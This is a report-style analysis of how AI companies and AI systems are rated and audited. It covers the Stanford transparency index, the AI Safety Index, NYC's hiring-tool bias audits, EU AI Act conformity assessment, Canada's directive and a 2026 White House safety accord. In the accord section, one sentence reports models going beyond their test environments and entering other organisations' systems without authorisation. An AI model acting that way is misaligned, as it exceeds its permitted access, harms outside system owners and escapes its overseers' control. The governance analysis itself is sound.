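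However, the two scorers worked from the same information, and collecting it was less reliable. For the six companies that did not submit a report, the team and an AI agent searched public sources separately. The agent found more relevant information than the team on an average of 13 indicators per company, and less on eight. So two searches of the same sources differed on about a fifth of the indicators. People then had to check what the agent found, because some of it only looked relevant. The finished paper also has small inconsistencies, giving both 46 and 43 for Anthropic and both 31 and 28 for Meta. Only the higher figures produce the published average.

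#### Why the average fell

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41. The fall may not mean that companies became less transparent, because the team changed its method each time. In 2023 it searched for public information itself. In 2024 it scored reports that 14 companies had prepared, many with facts they had never published before. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports, and the team wrote the other six. It had also replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and changed another 36. Some of the old indicators had been too easy. For example, a company could earn a point for stating that its language model was capable of "text generation". The old set also left out newer subjects, such as synthetic training data.

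The average score of the seven companies that submitted reports in both 2024 and 2025 fell only slightly, because large gains at IBM and Writer nearly offset losses at the other five. Much of the overall drop therefore came from changes in which companies were in the index and who wrote the reports. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider.

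#### What companies' own submissions do to the scores

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those whose reports were written by the team averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. Companies can reveal facts that no outsider could find, and companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive anyway. To separate the two, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as released code. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 4.6 out of six on these, and the others scored 3.5. The others were about a quarter lower on these indicators but more than half lower on the whole index, so submitting a report probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

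All 13 companies could also respond to their first scores, and this raised the average by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19. These increases are less suspicious than similar ones would be after talks with the client in an ordinary audit, because the team publishes the reports and disclosing a new fact makes a company more transparent. But the scores partly measure how much effort a company puts into dealing with the index.

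A developer can also earn a point without giving the public the information. If it lacks a figure, for instance because its cloud provider holds it, it can say so and name the provider. A high score doesn't prove good conduct, since a company can be completely open about a bad practice.

Companies object mostly to disclosing the information, and less to how the team scores it. Of those that declined to take part, one didn't consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third was too busy. For 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary. Google argued that figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods, and that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact.

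Wan and colleagues reply that the differences between companies are too large for industry-wide pressures to explain. IBM earned all 34 points for resources, while OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic earned at most three each. IBM's score shows that disclosure is possible, but its model cost about $10 million to build, and the details are presumably worth less to rivals than those of a leading model.

### The AI Safety Index

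The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how responsibly they develop AI. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance, and information sharing. The evidence came from company documents, research, news reports, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas in their field.

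Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's grade is a C in the institute's tables and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but a C+ in one passage of the index. The institute appears to round down, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Even if all seven experts had graded every area, giving OpenAI 42 grades, raising about three of them by one step would have been enough for a C+.

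Nobody outside the institute can tell how closely the experts agreed, because it averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. It also sets no fixed weights within an area, so that experts can emphasise what they consider critical. That is a reasonable use of expertise, but it means two experts could give different grades because they read the evidence differently or because they care about different things. The experts' comments show at least one such split. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies also had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies received an F. If the institute published the individual grades without the experts' names, readers could calculate the agreement.

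The institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

Companies can affect their grades by answering the survey, because their answers give the experts more evidence and answering is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it in 2026. xAI did not and fell from fourth place to seventh, but the missing survey is at most part of the reason, because the experts also criticised the company for reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of minors. Google DeepMind told the Guardian in 2025 that an earlier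 edition did not take all of its safety work into account. An index based mainly on public evidence can miss unpublished work, though a company can address this by publishing more.

The institute changed much less between editions than the Stanford team did. It kept all 35 indicators from December 2025, when it graded eight companies, and added two more, along with Mistral and a new expert. The new indicators cover serious safety incidents and military use, which the institute wanted to include because they show harm outside the laboratory. Because these are two of the nine indicators in their area, grades there could still have fallen without any change in a company's conduct.

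### Comparing the two indices

Eight companies appear in both.

| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 |

The scores correlate at about 0.84 and the rankings at about 0.79. That is surprisingly close for indices with different subjects, though the comparison covers only eight companies, and the compilers looked at different models several months apart. Nearly all the agreement comes from the gap between the three leaders and the rest. Among the other five companies, the rankings correlate at only 0.2.

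DeepSeek accounts for much of the disagreement. It earns points for transparency because it publishes its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a good deal about how it built the model. It has no published safety framework, which greatly lowers its score in the AI Safety Index, but both results can be correct.

Agreement between indices can also come from shared material. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings, and also used SaferAI's evidence. If the two agree about a company's framework, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments.

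### What ESG ratings suggest

Investors have dealt with this problem for longer. ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and several agencies rate the same companies. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six of them in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. They divided the disagreement into three parts:

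| Source of disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Judging labour practices by staff turnover or by lawsuits from employees |
| Scope | 38% | Including lobbying or leaving it out |
| Weights | 6% | Counting labour practices for more than lobbying |

Scope is probably the main reason the two AI indices differ. The Transparency Index gives a third of its points for disclosures about data, computing power and other resources, which the AI Safety Index doesn't grade as a separate area. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the AI Safety Index's overall grade, and no company got more than a D+ in it. Without that area, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B−. A reader who thinks extreme risks from future AI are remote could reasonably prefer that figure, while one who thinks they are urgent might want existential safety to count for more.

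When tools are all meant to score the same thing, such as a vendor's AI governance, most disagreement would probably come from how they measure it. Most of them include human oversight, but one assessor might accept a written policy, another might sample the logs, and a third might plant mistakes to see whether recruiters catch them. The CV vendor could get three different marks for the same oversight. The two indices also measure differently where they overlap. Wan and colleagues ask whether a company discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers. The institute's experts also grade the policy's quality and the company's record, and they marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A company with a good policy and a bad record could do well on the disclosure question and poorly with the experts.

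Weights had little effect on ESG ratings overall, but they can change the order when scores are close, as when doubling the weight on security put the rival vendor ahead. In the AI Safety Index, each expert applies their own weights, so the effect of weighting can't be separated from the effect of measurement.

Differences in scope and weights usually reflect different aims, and averaging the results would hide a choice that the reader should make. Differences in measurement are more often a sign of error, at least when both assessors claim to measure the same thing. Berg and co-authors found that a rating agency's overall opinion of a company seemed to influence the scores it gave on specific subjects, an error that graders of AI companies could easily make too. The institute's experts know which company they are grading, so a general liking or distrust of it could affect their scores in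 every area.

An employer with two conflicting reports on the CV vendor can find out why they disagree by asking both assessors to judge the same ten controls using the same written criteria and evidence. If the assessors now agree, their earlier reports probably differed in the controls, criteria or evidence they used. If they still disagree, either someone has made a mistake or the criteria are too vague to support a conclusion.

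## New York City's mandatory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Vendors can choose whether to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, so the New York law is a rare chance to see what happens when AI audits are compulsory.

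### Which tools need an audit

The law places the duty on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not on the vendor. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

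Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends as much on how it uses the software as on the software itself. Suppose two of the CV vendor's customers use the same software to screen identical applicants. One interviews whoever the software ranks highest, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one, because it gives equal weight to the software's score, a recruiter's opinion and a work sample.

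The auditor must never have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, they must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule does not require the auditor to have a licence or training, and the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary includes the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and their results, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance and tell them how to request a different selection process, though it doesn't have to offer one.

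### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software shortlists 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, and the men's is 1. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

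Some tools only score applicants, and the employer decides later whom to interview. For these, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the women's ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 5 to 15, or 0.33, but the published audit would still report 1.

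Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 per cent in the highest-scoring groups, which gives a ratio of 0.33. Under the law, the employer could post that ratio and keep using the tool.

This makes some sense if the law is meant to work through publicity. As Wright and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, job seekers would see the ratios and make informed choices, and employers would have a reason to prefer fairer tools. Other bodies enforce the laws against discrimination, mainly the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the city's Commission on Human Rights. A pass mark would also be crude, because the ratio ignores who was qualified, as does the four-fifths rule with its threshold of 0.8. Wright and colleagues still think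 even an arbitrary minimum ratio could improve the law, because an employer with a bad ratio now has good reason to hide it.

The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, and the auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. It also doesn't have to check whether the software finds people who can do the job, so a tool that ranked a large pool of applicants at random would probably get excellent ratios.

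### Why a missing audit proves nothing

To find out how many employers complied, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list that consisted mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, plus popular internship providers and firms already known to have posted audits. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked everything the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed, which turned up two more audits.

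Among 391 employers, the students confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both. The students couldn't see notices that employers sent privately to applicants, and the sample leans towards professional jobs, but 18 audit reports is still very low for tools that are widespread according to surveys.

The figures don't show how many of the 373 employers without a posted audit broke the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of tool, may have decided that its use falls outside the definition, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an unpublished audit, or one posted where nobody can find it. If only the 18 employers that posted audits needed one, compliance was 100 per cent, but if 180 of the 391 did, it was at most 10 per cent. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation,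 in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law.

Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, which may be the clearest effect of the law that the study found. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer, in which it argued that its tool didn't need one.

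The published results were also suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad result could be sensible, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth much more.

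### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. They copied the results into a common format and checked each entry against the original.

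At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This share is much higher than nine in 386 (2.3 per cent), partly because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 37 per cent of audits would contain at least one. The later study also covered many more audits. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

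Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the formula leaves those people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone with missing data belonged to the same group:

lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

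The city's example of a CV-screening tool includes 250 people of unknown sex or race. The table treats all of them as being of unknown race and compares each group's selection rate with the 51.7 per cent for white applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Reported ratio | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 0.97 | 0.60 to 1.33 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.23 |
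| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

The extremes are very unlikely because they require all 250 people of unknown race to belong to one group. Under that assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the real audits could be below 0.8. If the people with missing data were spread across the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure is 28 per cent. In the last row, Native American applicants make up 1.6 per cent of those whose race is known, so the auditor could have left out their ratio under the 2 per cent exception.

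Pooling employers' data in one audit makes it hard to learn anything about a particular employer. Employers that use the same tool may share an audit if each has contributed its own data, and an employer that has never used the tool may rely on the audit without contributing any. Suppose one employer's software shortlists 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50. At the other employers in the pool, the same software shortlists 2,000 of 5,000 men and 1,900 of 5,000 women. The ratio in the shared audit is 0.94, and the first employer can post that result.

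Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data, and they did so in 16 per cent of the reports. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which provide no information about the tool. Each group's ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate.

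### The state's audit of the enforcers

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, is the fullest account of the findings. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but a law firm's summary has the same main figures.

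The city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Some companies may account for more than one of the 17, and nobody has established that they all broke the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had a formal workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and could have consulted the city's technology office but didn't.

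Otherwise the agency mostly waited for complaints. The state's auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools, and the website gave no clear instructions for filing one.

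In June 2025, the agency's commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this law and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga added that it had not received a significant number of complaints. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants often can't tell that software rejected them, and those with suspicions would have had trouble reaching the agency.

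In response to the audit, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, proper tracking of complaints, better reviews of bias audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. The 32 companies had all published audits, so reviewing them could not show how many other companies should have published one.

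### Enforcement in 2026

The agency has since changed, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November. It has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to identify any automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, and a bigger budget doesn't show that more employers now post audits. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other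 algorithms affect employees.

The city has a similar problem with its own AI. In August 2026, the Comptroller followed up on a 2023 audit of how city agencies govern AI. The news site Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially implemented each of the three earlier recommendations, and that its technology office still had no finished requirements for approving AI tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* adds that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, that some risk assessments are voluntary, and that no complete inventory exists.

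The technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean better reporting or more tools, and nobody can tell which without a complete inventory. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to assess agencies' tools and handle complaints from the public. It was due by June 2026, but by late summer the city had budgeted six positions for it and announced little else.

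### What failed

The rule on coverage weakened the law most. Even with excellent inspectors, an employer could lawfully avoid an audit by giving the software's score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion. A better audit method wouldn't have helped applicants to the many employers that posted nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool. With both changes, an inspector who found an employer using such software without a registered audit would have found a violation.

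One could instead blame enforcement, since the rule defines which uses need an audit and employers can interpret it freely only because nobody checks their reasoning. Wright and colleagues thought the agency had no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the state's auditors found it had this power and rarely used it. If the auditors are right, the agency could have asked a sample of the silent employers how they choose whom to interview. Each inquiry would have been laborious, though, because whether an audit is required depends on how much weight recruiters actually give a score, and an employer can easily write a policy saying they give it little.

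Weak enforcement was a separate failure. The agency didn't need a better definition to check 32 public audits, but it missed most of the problems the state's auditors saw in them.

The audit method was the least serious of the three problems. It is narrow, and missing data can make a ratio almost meaningless, but the calculation is easy to do and to repeat. In about half of the audits, it produced results that employers would rather not publish. An inspector who read the reports carefully could also have caught some of the worst faults, such as the random scores.

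## Where the law accepts self-assessment and where it asks for outsiders

New York City makes employers that use CV-ranking software hire an outside auditor. A regulator can instead let the vendor declare that its product meets the law, and punish the vendor if the declaration is false. The European Union and Canada rely mostly on such declarations, even for systems they consider risky. The US federal government has so far asked developers only for voluntary promises.

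### What a regulator gains and loses

Suppose 1,000 vendors each sell one hiring product, and 100 of the products break the law. As in the earlier examples, an outside assessor passes 95 per cent of sound products and 20 per cent of bad ones. Each check costs €50,000. The regulator could require a check of every product before sale, or accept vendors' own declarations and check a random 5 per cent of products afterwards.

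| | Check everyone before sale | Accept declarations, check 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 1,000 | 50 |
| Total cost | €50 million | €2.5 million |
| Bad products found | 80 | About 4 |
| Bad products still on sale | 20 | About 96 |
| Sound products wrongly failed | 45 | About 2 |

Checking every product finds far more bad ones, but it costs 20 times as much and holds back 45 sound ones. If 20 assessors can each handle ten products a year, the last vendor would also wait five years.

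Declarations therefore have to work mainly by deterrence. For a vendor that cares only about money, a false declaration pays if

cost of complying > chance of getting caught × penalty

With these figures, the vendor's chance of getting caught is 4 per cent (5 per cent are inspected, and the assessor catches 80 per cent of those). If compliance costs €200,000, only a penalty above €5 million will deter the vendor. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that neglects its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, and in 2026 the EU extended this rule to somewhat larger companies. A vendor with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000, so inspectors would have to catch a third of false declarations to deter it. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which might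 deter the vendor more than the fine.

The two approaches also draw on different expertise. The vendor's engineers know the software better than any outsider, but they tend to test it in ways they have already thought of. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, argues that outsiders using a different method can show whether a developer's conclusions about safety are sound.

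### The EU's two routes

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it belongs to one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education and employment. AI that serves as a safety component in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

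Under internal control, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The other route involves a notified body, an assessment organisation that a national authority has designated. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who may use which route, and the 2026 amendments changed some of the rules for products.

| System | Example | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Facial recognition | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
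| The other seven areas (points 2 to 8) | CV-ranking software | The provider |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I, Section A) | A medical device | Whoever the product law requires |

Harmonised standards are European standards written to support a law. Common specifications are requirements that the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing.

So the EU regards the CV vendor's product as high-risk but still lets the vendor assess it alone. When an Annex III system has no standard to follow, a biometrics provider has to bring in a notified body, while a hiring vendor still assesses itself and interprets the law on its own.

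Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, adding AI to a regulated product does not automatically require an outside assessment. If a product law lets manufacturers skip the notified body by following harmonised standards, a manufacturer that adds AI keeps that option, provided it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

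A provider can also conclude that a system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. Before selling the system, it must register the system in an EU database and write down its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see. This resembles the decision that let so many New York employers skip an audit, except that here the decision is recorded. The CV vendor probably couldn't use the exemption, because the Act doesn't allow it for systems that profile people.

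### What the notified body does, and who chooses it

On the outside route, described in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the technical documentation for the particular AI system and the provider's quality management system, which is how the provider organises the design, testing and monitoring of its products. The notified body then keeps the quality system under surveillance.

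The provider normally chooses the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as other client-paid audits. But under the Act, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place for biometric systems intended for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities.

The 2026 amendments add another exception. The Commission's AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exclusions. If such a system needs an outside assessment, a notified body carries it out on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays the notified body directly but is no longer its client in the usual sense. This resembles the reform in Gujarat, where plants didn't pick their auditors. However, the European rule will affect few systems and includes neither systematic re-checks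 nor a bonus for accuracy.

### What internal control requires

The wording of *Annex VI* is short. The provider has to

- verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act
- examine the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements
- verify that the design process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

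Meeting the requirements themselves takes much more work. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns them into questions, starting with whether the provider has a risk management system, used good data for training and testing, and prepared the technical documentation. The Act also requires automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and security.

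For the CV vendor, the file would describe the ranking model and its data, the tests and their results, the known risks to applicants, and how recruiters can overrule a ranking. The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the sign that a product meets European requirements. The Spanish AI regulator, AESIA, covers both steps in its guideline on conformity assessment. The vendor must keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified documentation form.

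This is a first-party assessment, but unlike with a five-minute questionnaire, the vendor must have a file that an authority can request and takes legal responsibility for what it signs. If the vendor claims that recruiters can overrule the software, an inspector can check that claim against the design documents and the product. But Annex VI doesn't require anyone outside the vendor's team to repeat any of the tests.

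A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The vendor ships a new model every month, so it would have to decide each time whether the change is substantial, and it makes that decision alone too.

### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 42001

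A provider that follows a harmonised standard can gain a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements covered by the standard unless they have evidence that it doesn't. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, states that this presumption depends on the standard's publication in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first reviews each standard to see whether it reflects the law accurately, according to its *General FAQ*.

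An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The CV vendor could reuse much of the paperwork, such as its risk assessments and list of models, but it would still have to show that the product meets each legal requirement.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been writing a European standard for quality management, EN 18286. They were so far behind that they adopted exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in consultation can skip the final vote, and the drafting committee deals with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

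CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as approved in June 2026 but still not harmonised. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, reports in *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* that the Commission has since cited the standard in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October. A vendor planning to rely on the standard should confirm the citation in the Journal itself.

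The Estonian standards body, EVS, expects EN 18286 to give companies a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17, which covers the quality management system. Accuracy, data and human oversight come under other articles, which need their own standards. So EN 18286 alone can't give the CV vendor a presumption that its rankings are accurate, or exempt a biometrics provider from assessment by a notified body.

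### The dates that now apply

The requirements for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months and the requirements for regulated products by a year. The European Union attributes the postponement to delays in producing standards, establishing national authorities and setting up the national framework for conformity assessment.

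| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements apply to the listed high-risk uses, including hiring |
| 28 January 2028 | Last day for notified bodies under the product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Until they obtain that designation, notified bodies from the product laws can assess AI under certain conditions, which should ease the shortage of assessors.

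Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are for public authorities. If the CV vendor sells its software before December 2027 and then does not change the design, it can keep selling it without a conformity assessment. A vendor that keeps changing its model will probably lose the exemption quickly, though it has a strong incentive to call its changes minor.

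Since the duty doesn't yet apply to hiring software, nobody knows how honestly vendors will complete their assessments or how often authorities will check them.

### Canada's directive

Canada has required a form of self-assessment for longer, but only from its own government. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department that uses a system must complete the questionnaire described earlier and publish it in English and French. The department must review and update the published version on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

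The department's lawyers have to advise from the concept stage, and its privacy officials review the assessment before publication. They are outside the project team but work for the same department, so their review is still first-party. The Government of Canada also tells departments to have documents ready in case someone asks for evidence.

Peer review is the main outside check, and whether a department needs it depends on the system's impact level. Level I systems need none. In the 2023 version of the directive, Levels II and III required at least one expert and Level IV normally two, and the department had to publish the review or a summary. The department could choose a contractor, an academic or a specialist from elsewhere in government. Since the level is based on the department's own answers, a department that answers too optimistically can avoid peer review.

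Little is known about compliance. The Treasury Board Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees it and helps departments answer the questions, but doesn't publish the rate of compliance with the tool. Anyone can read the published assessments, but as in New York, a missing one is hard to interpret, because the department may have no such system or may have ignored the directive. Published answers aren't always careful either. The department behind the benefits system discussed earlier published a form with contradictory answers about connections to other IT systems.

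Even so, those inconsistent answers are public, so a researcher or a claimant's lawyer can use them. The AI Act doesn't require the CV vendor to publish its technical documentation, so a rejected applicant in Europe will usually have much less information.

### The White House accord

In the US, federal testing of the most capable AI models is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit these models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the government gained no power to approve or block a release.

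On 29 September the president and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
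- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord followed several incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

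The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December.

| By | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical safety controls |
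| 31 January 2027 | To adopt minimum standards for those controls and, as a goal only, to have the board's independent committee meet about compliance |

The law sets no date for finishing the audit, so a company can meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing an engagement letter. It must also hire the auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, even though an auditor needs criteria to reach a conclusion. If each company's own standards become the criteria, a developer with lax standards could get a better report than a stricter competitor.

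It's also unclear what the auditors will do. Frontier Model Forum lists extra expertise and extra staff during busy testing periods among the things outsiders can provide, and notes that such work is less about evaluating safety claims. A developer could hire a firm for this work and call the firm an external evaluator. Little would prevent this because, as Desai objected, the accord doesn't define independence.

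The president called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws may eventually follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

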